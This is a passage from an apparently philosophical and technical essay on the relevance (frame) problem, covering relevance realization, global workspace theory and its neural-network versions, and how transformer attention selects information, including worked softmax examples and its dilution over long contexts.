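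Dreyfus's proposal also leaves out how the right influences get into the system. Hunger affects the response in the equation because the equation has a term for hunger. A caller's brain would need something like a term for weddings, and for anything else that might affect a telephone call. Dreyfus wrote that our familiarity with the world lets us "step back and figure out what is relevant and how", but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he didn't explain how we do this.

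### Relevance within a context and across contexts

Wheeler divides the relevance problem in two. The intra-context problem is how a mechanism can act appropriately within a given context, and the inter-context problem is how it can adapt to new contexts when there is no fixed list of them. A robot making tea faces the intra-context problem when it decides what to do with the spoon, and the inter-context problem when smoke starts coming from the next room.

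For the intra-context problem, he proposes special-purpose mechanisms that respond only to what matters. His main example is a robot that Barbara Webb built in the 1990s to model how a female cricket finds a singing male. The eardrum nearer the sound vibrates more strongly, and the cricket turns to that side. A neuron between each ear and the legs has activity that decays at a rate that fits the rhythm of the male's song, so a sound with a different rhythm doesn't produce the right movements. The noise of a passing lorry doesn't affect where the cricket walks, so the cricket doesn't have to classify it as irrelevant. Within its tiny domain, the cricket is the kind of system Dennett wanted, one that genuinely ignores things.

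Unlike Dreyfus, Wheeler thinks representations are harmless if they belong to a mechanism of this kind. In 1992, Franceschini, Pichon and Blanes described a robot with an eye modelled partly on a fly's, which steers towards a light while avoiding obstacles. Its motion detectors work only while it is moving, so each movement gives it a temporary map of the directions in which obstacles lie. The robot combines this map with the direction of the light, chooses the clear heading closest to the light, moves, and makes a new map. It never calculates an obstacle's shape or absolute position, so it has no large model to keep up to date.

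Fodor could have accepted all this, because the cricket's hearing is much like one of his modules. His puzzle about unencapsulated thinking is much closer to the inter-context problem, and Wheeler concedes that it is mysterious how any collection of special-purpose mechanisms could solve that problem.

For the inter-context problem he turns to "continuous reciprocal causation", a term from the philosopher Andy Clark. In such a system, many parts influence each other at the same time, and the role of each part can change radically. One example is the GasNet, an artificial neural network whose neurons exchange ordinary signals and also release a simulated gas. The gas spreads through the network and changes how other neurons respond, so a network of very few neurons can reorganise itself while it runs. Phil Husbands and colleagues used simulated evolution to design GasNets that controlled robots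 in simple homing and discrimination tasks.

Wheeler admits that the evidence is "far from decisive". It is weaker than that suggests, since neither kind of task requires a robot to cope with an open-ended range of situations. A network that can reorganise itself can also do so in ways that don't help the robot. Wheeler relies on evolution or learning to tune the system, so most of the explanation would have to come from how they do that.

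Rietveld, in *Context-switching and responsiveness to real relevance*, doubts that the two problems are separate. He discusses utilization behaviour, a condition that can follow frontal lobe damage, in which patients pick up and use familiar objects whether or not there is any reason to. A patient may put on glasses although nothing is wrong with his eyes, undress on seeing a bed in someone else's house, or eat the examiner's apple. These actions are technically correct, since undressing is a good response to a bed if the bed is the whole context, but the patients are not responding to what is relevant. Rietveld concludes that even the intra-context problem requires sensitivity to the full situation, so reciprocal causation must be the more basic mechanism there too. Wheeler had treated reciprocal causation and the special-purpose mechanisms as equally basic.

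These patients also pose a problem for the view that direct responses to the surroundings are enough, because they respond more directly than healthy people do. The usual hypothesis is that the damage affects a brain system for internally driven action, which normally restrains another system that reacts to whatever is in view. Rietveld also notes that the patients aren't distressed by their mistakes. In his view, a healthy person's needs, interests and preferences determine which objects invite action. The presence of an apple doesn't determine whether it is the right moment to eat it.

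### Relevance realization

In 2012, John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, and his colleagues proposed a theory of how those inner influences might work. They doubted there could be a science of relevance itself, because relevant things have nothing in common. A storm, a wedding and a bomb on a wagon are relevant for different reasons. But the features that make organisms fit, such as wings and thorns, also have little in common, and Darwin could still explain how organisms come to be fit. Vervaeke and his colleagues wanted a similar explanation of how a mind comes to treat things as relevant, a process they called relevance realization.

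They propose pairs of opposing processes, like the two branches of the nervous system that speed up and slow down the heart. One pair balances general rules against the details of the case, another balances exploiting what has worked against exploring something new, and a third balances concentrating on one goal against spreading effort over several. All three reflect a tension between efficiency and resilience. A caller who simply dials is being efficient, while one who first considers whether the friend is home is preparing for things to go wrong. Feedback from the agent's actions adjusts the balance without a central controller.

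The result is a "salience landscape", in which a few things stand out and the rest fade. *From Representation to Enactment* (Carl, Mizowaki and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to translators, who could never compare every possible reading and wording of a text. On this account, a translator keeps adjusting how much weight to give the text, the available tools and the conventions of the trade until the most suitable options stand out, and each choice changes what stands out next. Someone translating an English contract, for instance, would see "consideration" as a legal term without first thinking of kindness.

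The trade-offs are real, but balancing them well doesn't determine what an agent should think about. R1D1 could have divided its time perfectly between exploiting and exploring and still have explored irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the walls. Programs that learn from rewards have balanced exploration against exploitation for decades, and what they find still depends heavily on the rewards they get and how they represent their situation. The theory has so far produced more conceptual work than experiments, although some recent software for language-model agents borrows from it.

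### Does an agent have to be alive?

Vervaeke is also a co-author of a much stronger claim. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, hold that agency and cognition are fundamentally not computational. An organism has to turn a vague predicament into a well-defined problem before it can apply any rules, and they argue that no algorithm can fully capture how it does so. The case draws on Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, and can be set out like this:

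1. A living thing constantly makes and maintains its own parts, which biologists call autopoiesis. It therefore has a goal of its own, which is to stay alive.
2. Things are relevant to an agent only in the light of goals of its own.
3. An algorithm's goals always come from outside, from the people who design, train or use it.
4. Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, and most problems are ill-defined.
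5. An algorithm exists in a "small world" of instructions, data and a computing environment, where everything is already well-defined.
6. So an algorithm never faces the relevance problem, and can only imitate the agents that solve it.

A bacterium that swims towards food meets the conditions because it would die without food, but a language model doesn't, however much text it has learned from. Jaeger writes that an algorithm can't switch frames because it has only one, in which "nothing and everything is relevant at the same time". He predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

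The premise about goals of one's own is doubtful. A secretary who calls a client for an employer got the goal from someone else, but still has to think of the storm and the wedding. Jaeger could answer that the secretary is alive and has other goals, but the secretary's wish to stay alive doesn't explain how the wedding comes to mind.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, accepts that language models don't maintain themselves and that their goals come from users' prompts, but argues that they can still focus on what is relevant because they absorb human values along with knowledge from text. He describes how evolution gave animals internal tests that stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it. Language models have no such drives, but they learn from text by people who do. If he is right, an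 agent can learn what matters from others without having anything at stake itself.

The small-world premise confuses the precision of an input with the precision of the problem it poses. Every pixel in a digital photograph has an exact value, but it may still be unclear whether the dark shape in the corner is a dog or a bag. Similarly, "Can you sort this out before she gets back?" is an exact string of characters but a very ill-defined problem. An algorithm that receives the message has to deal with the ambiguity as much as a person does.

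Current AI agents do deal with the frame problem. Jaeger listed seven abilities that make up general intelligence and argued that only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning can be formalised. He considered common sense and coping with ambiguity out of reach, with no realistic prospect of that changing soon. Coding agents built on language models now start from complaints as vague as "the export is broken". They work out which of several thousand files might be involved, test a guess by running the program, and try another explanation if the result isn't what they expected. They resemble Brooks's robots a little, since they often reread a file or rerun a test instead of deducing what their last change left unaffected. They overlook things and follow false leads, as people do, but the argument was that algorithms can't determine what is relevant at all.

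Jaeger calls what such systems do "mimicry". The distinction between mimicry and the real thing may matter a great deal for whether a program is conscious or cares about anything. It matters less for determining what is relevant, because an agent that imitates someone choosing the right file has still chosen the right file.

His point about goals has held up better, because people still give these agents their tasks. But an agent whose goal is to survive still has to work out what threatens its survival. R1's only task was to fend for itself, and it still overlooked the bomb.

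## How was attention first proposed as an answer?

William James described attention as the mind taking possession of one of several possible objects or trains of thought. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines it as selecting some of the available information and necessarily excluding the rest. In 2005, Shanahan and Baars argued that a psychological theory of how people make this selection can also explain how they find what is relevant.

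People have to select because they can attend to very little at once. For example, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that someone concentrating on one thing can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit, and that someone dealing with one stimulus may perceive the next stimulus hundreds of milliseconds late.

Psychologists often compare attention to a spotlight. The comparison doesn't explain the hard part, which is how to aim the spotlight. Whatever aims it would already have to know what is relevant.

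### Baars's global workspace

In 1988, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed a mechanism in which no separate process has to direct attention. According to his global workspace theory, the mind contains many specialist processes, such as ones for recognising faces or keeping one's balance. They work unconsciously and in parallel, and compete for access to a workspace that has room for very little. The workspace then broadcasts the winner's content to all the other processes, whose responses compete in the next round. On this theory, a person is conscious of whatever is in the workspace.

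The design came from AI. In *Global workspace theory of consciousness*, Baars (2005) credits Allen Newell and his co-workers with showing that separate sources of knowledge can share a "blackboard" and solve problems that none could solve alone.

Brain imaging supports the idea of a broadcast. In one study that Shanahan and Baars describe, words activated only the visual word areas of the brain when people perceived them unconsciously, but also activated the parietal and prefrontal cortex when people saw them consciously. Dehaene and Naccache add that a stimulus exactly at the threshold of awareness sometimes sets off widespread, lasting activity and sometimes doesn't, an all-or-none effect called ignition. These findings concern what happens after something enters the workspace, so they don't explain why the right thing enters, which is the relevance problem.

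### Many judges instead of one

Shanahan and Baars think that Fodor and Dennett went wrong by asking how a thought process selects its information. They ask how the information becomes available to it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Dennett's robots and Fodor's thinker have one central process that takes one step at a time. Everything else waits until the central process asks for it.
2. A process like this has to examine irrelevant items to find out that they are irrelevant.
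3. But each specialist could judge for itself whether its information bears on what is in the workspace.
4. If all the specialists do this at once, adding more of them doesn't make the judging take longer.
5. Only the winner's content enters the workspace, so thinking remains a single sequence of steps, although it draws on everything the specialists know.
6. A thought process can therefore use information from any domain without searching all of them.

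Their example is a person who sees an elephant in an inkblot. A central process would have to check whether the blot is a face, then a butterfly, and so on. In the workspace model, one specialist process constantly checks for elephant shapes. It responds strongly to this blot, so "elephant" enters the workspace.

The bomb room might go as follows, with invented bids between 0 and 1:

| Cycle | In the workspace | Responses and bids |
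|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get the battery out of the room | Planning: pull the wagon out (0.7). Wall colours: nothing (0) |
| 2 | Pull the wagon out | Carried objects: the bomb will come too (0.9). Sounds: the wheels will squeak (0.2). Wall colours: nothing (0) |
| 3 | The bomb will come too | Grasping: lift the battery off the wagon first (0.8). Wall colours: nothing (0) |
| 4 | Lift the battery off the wagon | No objections, so the robot acts |

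R1 in effect acted after the first cycle. R1D1 and R2D1 spent their time on matters such as wall colour, which take up no time in the workspace in this design. The specialist for wall colours still has to check each broadcast, so the parallel design saves time but not work. Shanahan and Baars reply that a brain with 100 billion neurons has plenty of room for parallel work.

Even a brain that size couldn't have a specialist for every possible conclusion, since there was no end to the conclusions R1D1 could have drawn. The robot in the table does well partly because it has a specialist for carried objects and none for comparing the wheels' revolutions with the number of wheels. Evolution, learning or a programmer must already have divided the world in a useful way.

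### Analogy as the hardest test

Fodor considered analogy the extreme case of unencapsulated thinking, so Shanahan and Baars test their proposal on computer models of analogy. Most of these models follow the psychologist Dedre Gentner, who explained analogy as a mapping between the structures of two descriptions. For example, the planets might map onto an atom's electrons and the sun onto its nucleus. Each element may correspond to only one element in the other description, and matching elements must have matching parts.

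Two of the programs, SME and ACME, find such mappings but need both descriptions as input. The relevance problem arises a step earlier, when someone who is thinking about atoms has to retrieve the solar system from everything else in memory. Three other models address retrieval:

- ARCS first finds candidates with similar meanings, then checks how well their structures fit. On a serial machine, the number of steps grows like n²m⁴, where n is the number of stored descriptions and m is the number of statements in the largest one. Doubling the size of the memory therefore quadruples the work.
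- MAC/FAC, short for "many are called, few are chosen", applies a crude, cheap filter to every stored description and runs SME only on the best candidates. With enough parallel hardware, the time depends on m but not on n.
- LISA activates the statements in its small working memory one at a time, and all of long-term memory responds to each in parallel. It also reproduces some of the trouble that people have with unnatural analogies.

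Shanahan and Baars concede that ARCS gives them only modest support. They prefer LISA because its combination of serial and parallel steps resembles a workspace with a broadcast.

These models are good evidence that retrieval from a large memory can be fast, but weaker evidence that it finds what matters, because a crude filter can discard the best analogy and ARCS relies on similarities of meaning that people coded in advance. Shanahan and Baars also only argue for the link to the workspace and didn't build a system that draws analogies this way. *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace* (Shanahan, 2006) does, however, present a working program, which controlled a virtual robot in a T-shaped maze. Shanahan describes it as "very small and simple" in his overview *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind*.

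### What sets the strength of a bid?

The robot noticed the bomb because one specialist bid 0.9 and another bid 0.2. Shanahan and Baars discuss such numbers only in a footnote, where they suggest that each process could rate its own relevance and the highest rating could win. The Conscious Turing Machine, a formal model based on Baars's theory, works similarly. *Digging into CTM's consciousness* (2025) describes its processors as attaching weights to their own pieces of information, which then compete.

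But a rating of relevance is what the robot lacked. If the specialist for sounds had bid 0.95, the robot would have thought about squeaking wheels while it pulled the bomb. That specialist can't determine that the bomb matters more, because it has information only about sounds. The designers can't fix its bids at a low value either, because the squeak would matter a lot if noise could set off the bomb. Fodor could say that relevance still depends on the whole system of beliefs, and that each specialist has access to only a small part of it.

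The best reply is that a specialist has a much easier question to answer than R2D1 had. It receives the current goal or plan in the broadcast and has to rate only its own information. The agent can also recover from a wrong rating. According to *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), Baars held that to stay in the workspace, information needs both strong activation and positive feedback from the processes that receive it. If no other specialist can use the information about the squeak, it drops out, and information about the bomb may replace it. Over time, the agent can learn to lower the bids of specialists whose past contributions weren't useful.

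This reply seems to me mostly right, but it doesn't eliminate the problem.

A wrong bid uses up a cycle while the bomb is ticking. Reaching the wedding also takes several rounds, because the plan to phone has to bring up the friend, the friend has to bring up the family, and each has to win its round. Shanahan and Baars overstate their result when they conclude that the spectre of the frame problem "is dissolved". They have replaced an endless search with the task of setting many bids so that the right specialist usually wins. This is progress, because a system can learn to set the bids from its successes and failures.

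### Workspaces that learn

VanRullen and Kanai (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, proposed a workspace made of neural networks. Separately trained networks, for instance for vision, language and movement, would each produce a "key" describing their current content. The current task would supply a "query", and a network whose key matched the query would gain access to the workspace. A very strong or surprising input would have a "master key" that works whatever the task is. The workspace would then broadcast the winning content by translating it into the internal code of every other network. The system would learn these translations without matched examples by translating content into another code and back, and reducing the difference from the original. VanRullen and Kanai built none of this, and left open what goal should guide the training of the keys and queries.

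In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), including Yoshua Bengio, built a workspace with a few memory slots. Modules compete to write to the slots, based on how well keys match queries. In one version, only the five best-matching modules may write. All modules then read the updated slots. Training on the task adjusts the keys and queries, so nobody has to set the bids by hand.

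The clearest result came from a test of predicting the paths of bouncing balls. The network's prediction error was 0.083 without a workspace, 0.135 with a workspace of two slots, 0.035 with five slots, and 0.080 with ten. A limit on capacity therefore helped, as long as it wasn't too tight. In pairs of Atari games, the workspace improved the median score by 13 percent on the first game and 11 percent on the second. On a test of tracking hidden objects, it raised accuracy only from 70.8 to 71.3 percent, a gain about as large as the margins of error.

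Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, measured what selection contributes by itself. They trained a workspace on clean data, froze it, and then trained only a small selector on data in which some sources were corrupted. The selector first blends all the sources equally, then gives more weight to those that match the blend by a learned measure. In tests with images and descriptions of simple shapes, it had 4,544 adjustable parameters, compared with 92,578 and 113,340 in two rival systems, and it performed better than they did at most noise levels not used in training. A selector trained on one task, such as naming a shape's colour, helped just as much on the other four.

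This is direct evidence that a system can learn bids that carry over to new tasks. But the selector had at most three sources to weigh, and in these tests it mainly had to learn which ones were noisy. A source can be free of noise and still be irrelevant to the task. In another test, the team trained the selector together with the workspace to identify film genres from uncorrupted posters and plot summaries. Learned weights scored 65.3 out of 100, and random weights scored 60.4.

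A network can also have a workspace and not use it. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, tested this with small language models that answer questions such as "Where is the football?" One module has information about who holds each object, and another about where each person is. Suppose that Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. He and Wu replaced the first module's message with one from a different story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. There were three possible answers:

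- "Room", if the second module ignored the message.
- "Kitchen", if it passed on an answer that the message already contained.
- "Hospital", if it took Bill's name from the message and looked him up in its own memory.

In their main design, the answer was the equivalent of "hospital" in 97 percent of cases. The broadcast changed what the second module retrieved, as a thought of the friend would have to do to bring up the wedding. But another trained model barely used its broadcast, and two models that differed only in their training data used different methods: one passed on ready-made answers and the other combined information. Each story had only four objects, four people and four places, so the test shows how information moves between modules but doesn't measure how well they would find it among millions of facts.

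### Selection in real time

A robot has to keep selecting while its surroundings change. Nakanishi, Baba and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis on the Functional Advantages of the Selection-Broadcast Cycle Structure*, argue that repeated selection and broadcast suit this well. The robot can use its modules in any order, recall a past sequence of steps to save time, and let urgent information interrupt. If a part starts to slip from its grip, for example, the touch sensor's signal can enter the workspace at once and reach the modules for vision and movement. They ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that the benefits depend greatly on the quality of the selection and that it is an open question whether good enough selection is practical.

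Some recent designs use language models as the specialists. Shang's *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes several thoughts, a second scores each from −5 to +5, and a "meta agent" picks the winner. If recent thoughts become too similar, the system makes the first agent's output more random. The meta agent is the kind of central judge that Shanahan and Baars wanted to avoid. It can work because it compares only a few candidates, but the design then relies on the language model's own ability to tell what is relevant. *CTM-AI* (2026), which implements the Conscious Turing Machine, keeps the competition among processors, on the grounds that nobody knows beforehand which of them will be relevant.

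### A workspace that nobody designed

Language models may also develop something like a workspace in ordinary training. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a search inside the company's Claude models for patterns of activity that make the model more likely to say a particular word later. The researchers call this set of patterns the J-space. At any moment it contains perhaps a few dozen concepts and makes up under 10 percent of the model's internal activity.

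When Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" appears in the J-space, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. When they removed the most active contents of the J-space throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero.

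What enters the J-space depends partly on the task. Dehaene and Naccache point out that Claude tracks the number of characters in a line, which helps it predict line breaks, but that this count enters the J-space only when a task explicitly requires it. They also note that the dozens of concepts overlap a good deal and may amount to about six coherent ideas.

The resemblance to Baars's theory is only partial. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that the model has no obviously separate specialists and that it broadcasts information in a single pass through the network, without the brain's feedback loops. The researchers saw some competition for entry into the workspace, but it is unclear whether that competition is as sharp as ignition in the brain.

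Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, applied a similar method to models that answer questions about images. The concepts easiest to read from the model's internal states changed with the question, for example when it was about an object's colour rather than what the object was. In one model they followed through training, concepts from the image became readable early, but the model learned to select reliably among them only later.

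## How does a transformer decide which information to use?

Claude, like most current language models, is a transformer, a neural network that selects information through an operation called attention. For each token in the context (the text and other input that the model can use at a given step), attention scores how well the available tokens match it, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to blend the tokens' information. The workspaces of VanRullen and Kanai and of Goyal and colleagues borrow their keys and queries from this operation, but an ordinary transformer computes a separate blend for each token instead of selecting a winner for a single workspace.

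### An invention for translating long sentences

Attention of this kind comes from machine translation. Neural translation programs in 2014 usually compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, a list of numbers, and wrote the translation from that vector alone. Long sentences were translated less well because they had to fit into the same space as short ones. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) kept a separate vector for each source word. Before writing each new word, their network computed a weight for every source word and took the weighted average of the vectors. They described this as a soft search for the parts of the sentence most relevant to the next word.

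One test sentence is about a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital "based on his status as a health care worker". The network without attention translated the start of the sentence well but ended with French words meaning "depending on his state of health". On BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words scored 26.75 with attention and 17.82 without it.

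That network still processed the sentence one word after another. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) dropped the word-by-word processing and built the transformer, in which words affect each other only through attention. Any two words are then one step apart, however much text lies between them, and the network can process all the words of a training text at once. After three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors, it beat the best earlier results for English-to-German translation by more than 2 BLEU points.

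### Queries, keys and values

A transformer first looks up a vector for each token. This vector is the same wherever the token occurs, so "line" starts out with the same numbers in a text about telephones as in one about laundry. Attention then adds information from other tokens. The network multiplies each token's vector by three tables of learned numbers to get three new vectors:

- The query represents the kind of information that would be useful at this position.
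- The key represents the kind of information that the token can supply.
- The value is the information that the token passes on.

Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole operation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in a query or key. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Softmax turns a token's scores s₁, s₂, … into weights:

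weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

This example uses invented numbers to follow what happens to the last word of the phrase "broken telephone line". Here d is 4, and the query of "line" is (2, 1, 0, 1).

| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| broken | (0, 1, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | (0, 10) |
| telephone | (3, 0, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | (10, 0) |
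| line | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | (2, 2) |

The last step is to blend the values:

0.114 × (0, 10) + 0.844 × (10, 0) + 0.042 × (2, 2) ≈ (8.5, 1.2)

If the first entry stood for telephony and the second for damage, the blend would be mostly about telephones and slightly about damage. The network adds this blend to the old vector of "line". In "broken washing line", the word "washing" could have much the same key as "telephone", because it also specifies the kind of line. But its value would be different, so "line" would end up with a different vector.

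Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. If a query and a key each have 64 entries, all independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their dot product typically differs from zero by about 8. With scores that large, softmax would give one token nearly all the weight before the network had learned anything, and the gradients would be too small for it to learn well. Dividing by √64 reduces the typical score to about 1, so the weight is spread over more tokens.

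A model that writes text also can't use words it has not yet written. A causal mask therefore sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. For example, "line" can take information from the earlier word "telephone", but not the reverse.

Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in the tables that produce the queries, keys and values. The numbers start out random. The network predicts the next token of a text, and the training program then changes every number slightly in the direction that would have made the correct token more probable. If more weight on "telephone" would have helped to predict "engineer" as the next word, the query and the key for "telephone" will match slightly better after the change.

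### Heads and layers

A word can depend on others in several ways, so a transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own tables. The original transformer used eight heads. In principle, one head can link a verb to its subject while another links a pronoun to its noun. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) discuss the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", in which "it" gets its meaning from "class".

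Attention heads in trained models rarely focus on a single kind of token. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, a small open model, put their attention weight while the model processed novels. He sorted the targets into twelve kinds, such as the previous token, the start of a sentence, or an earlier occurrence of the same word. Only one head kept almost entirely to a single kind, and 1,005 spread their weight widely.

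After the heads, a small network processes each token separately, and then the next layer starts again with attention. Stacking layers allows the model to find tokens that matter only in combination with others. Suppose the context contains "Anna is Paul's daughter. Anna's wedding is today", followed by the question of whether to phone Paul:

1. In one layer, the second "Anna" can take information from the first sentence, so its vector now also represents being Paul's daughter.
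2. In the next layer, "wedding" can take that information from "Anna".
3. In a third layer, a query from the question about Paul can match "wedding", although the sentence about the wedding never mentions him.

A trained network may well spread this process over many heads and layers, or do it another way, but this example shows how attention can make the connection without testing every combination of sentences.

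### Does learned relevance answer Fodor?

Long before transformers existed, some philosophers held that the frame problem was unsolvable for classical cognitive science but easy for neural networks. Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, examined one reason for this optimism: intrinsic representations, which have the structure of the things they represent built in. In a scale model of a kitchen, the toy spoon moves along with the toy cup without a rule about spoons. Haselager and Van Rappard thought the way neural networks spread each piece of information over many numbers looked promising, but they doubted that it could do everything intrinsic representations required.

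Transformers have made the dispute more concrete. Apart from the causal mask, no rule limits in advance which tokens in the context can affect which others, so attention is informationally unencapsulated within the context. Whether one token matters to another also depends on the rest of the context, because after the first layer the queries and keys contain information from other tokens. Grindrod (2026) argues in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* that the architecture implies a new theory of how context and meaning are related.

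A transformer learns what is relevant from its training text. *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) compares training to the experimental method, in which a scientist varies one circumstance at a time to find out whether it affects the result. In "She opened the umbrella because it was …", replacing "umbrella" with "window" changes which words are likely to come next, but replacing "She" with "He" hardly does. A network that trains on billions of words is exposed to enough variation to learn which words make a difference in which contexts, so nobody has to write axioms specifying what is irrelevant.

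This casts doubt on the fourth premise of Fodor's argument, that a local process would have to search the whole system of beliefs, which is far too large to search. Full attention does go through the whole context, which is practical because each comparison is small and the hardware does many at once. *LiteTopK* (2026) reports that contexts of a million tokens are increasingly common.

Attention also shows how a local step can depend on the wider context. Each comparison involves only two vectors, so the computation is still local in Fodor's sense, but earlier layers have already changed those vectors based on the surrounding text. If we delete the sentence "Anna is Paul's daughter", the starting vector of "wedding" stays the same, but its vector a few layers later is different. Fodor's argument works well for symbols whose form never changes, such as sentences in a database, but less well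 for vectors that change with context.

The general knowledge that parents go to their children's weddings is in the numbers that the network learned, so it doesn't have to be in the context. Because these numbers affect every vector that passes through the network, the model doesn't have to find that knowledge as a separate sentence and judge whether it applies.

Heylighen concludes that language models avoid the frame problem. He calculates that a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms, far too many to evaluate. A model that chooses one word at a time, guided by attention to the preceding words, scores only 10,000 candidates 500 times, or five million in all. This reduction is useful only if the scores are good, because a model with random weights would be just as fast but would write nonsense.

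Fodor's defenders can reply that training has only moved the problem, partly into the data and partly into the choice of context. The network learned that weddings matter to phone calls from text written by people who had already worked that out. And attention can't pick out Anna's wedding unless someone has put it in the context. A person phoning a friend can draw on decades of memories, and even a million-token context would hold only a small part of them.

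The point about data isn't very damaging, because people also learn from others what matters, and we still say they know it. The objection would be serious if models could only repeat connections from the training text, but coding agents also find faults in private programs that nobody has written about. The point about context is stronger, because Fodor's premise concerned everything a thinker knows, and attention selects only from what is already in the context. For an agent with large files or a long history, some other process has to select what goes into the context.

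Oskin's evidence suggests that attention over long distances can also be cruder than the wedding example implies. The models he measured could find a distant passage by a word it shared with the question, but usually not by a description of the same thing. Finding a passage by description worked 95 percent of the time near the front of the window, but only 0 to 16 percent of the time at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Matching shared words, as a search engine does, would miss a wedding that the question doesn't mention. The models were Mistral-7B and two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best current models, so the result may not hold for those. Oskin also describes a workaround in which the model first names the described thing, then uses the name to find the distant text.

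### The weight that is left for one token

The number of comparisons in full attention grows with the square of the text's length. With a causal mask, each head of each layer makes about half a million comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and about half a trillion for a text of a million tokens. This counts as tractable by the textbook definition, but it takes a lot of computation.

A faster computer wouldn't help with the second limit, which comes from softmax. Since e raised to any power is greater than zero, every token that the mask allows gets some weight, however irrelevant it is. Suppose one relevant token scores 8 above all the others, which score the same. Its weight among N tokens is

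e⁸ / (e⁸ + N − 1)

A score lead of 8 gives the relevant token e⁸, or about 2,981, times the weight of each other token. That amounts to 75 percent of the total weight among 1,000 tokens, but only 3 percent among 100,000, with the other 97 percent spread across tokens that each get almost none. To keep its 75 percent, the relevant token would need a lead of 12.6. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the general rule that the lead has to grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

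A trained network can't increase the lead forever, because its fixed parameters and finite vocabulary put a bound on every score. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves from this that the attention weights of every head that attends to the whole input must spread out once the input is long enough. This doesn't mean that models fail at the lengths people use today, because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A lead of 14.9 would be enough for a million tokens.

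In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observed this dilution in a small model they had trained to name the document that answers a question. In one important layer, the right document accounted for 0.91 of the attention output with 500 documents in the context, but only 0.01 with 10,000 documents, or roughly a million tokens. The total output shrank by only about a third, so the later layers still received a strong signal, but almost all of it came from irrelevant documents.

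Multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents helped, because it widens the gap between the highest score and the others as documents are added. Another remedy used the model's own attention scores to shortlist 256 documents partway through the network and ignored the rest in the later layers. With 10,000 documents, this raised the share of correct answers from 0.2 to 18.8 percent, close to the 20.2 percent of a conventional search method built on the same base model.

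Another option is to replace softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses a family of functions called α-entmax, which can give a token a weight of exactly zero. In the simplest case, with α = 2, a token whose score is 1 higher than every other token's gets all the weight, however many other tokens there are. This is closer to truly ignoring information, as Dennett wanted. The danger is that a slightly wrong score can remove a fact completely.

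A related theorem concerns single words that can change the meaning of a whole text, such as a "not" in the middle of a contract. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, prove that for a broad class of transformers, changing a small enough fraction of the tokens barely changes the prediction of the next one, as long as the last token stays the same. In a long enough text, a single word is a small enough fraction. They tested this by replacing a few digits at random in a row of 190 zeros. Replacing only one digit never changed the digit a model predicted next.

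That is weak evidence of a practical fault, because a person might also continue such a row with a zero. The theorem is more worrying, since the relevance problem is largely about rare facts that outweigh everything else. But it doesn't establish how long a text must be before one word stops mattering, and for a good model that length could exceed any context in use.

### Why position matters

A fact's position in the context often affects whether a model uses it, though it should not. Models tend to use information best when it is at the beginning or end of a long text, and less well when it is in the middle. Part of this bias comes from the architecture, as a calculation with three tokens can show.

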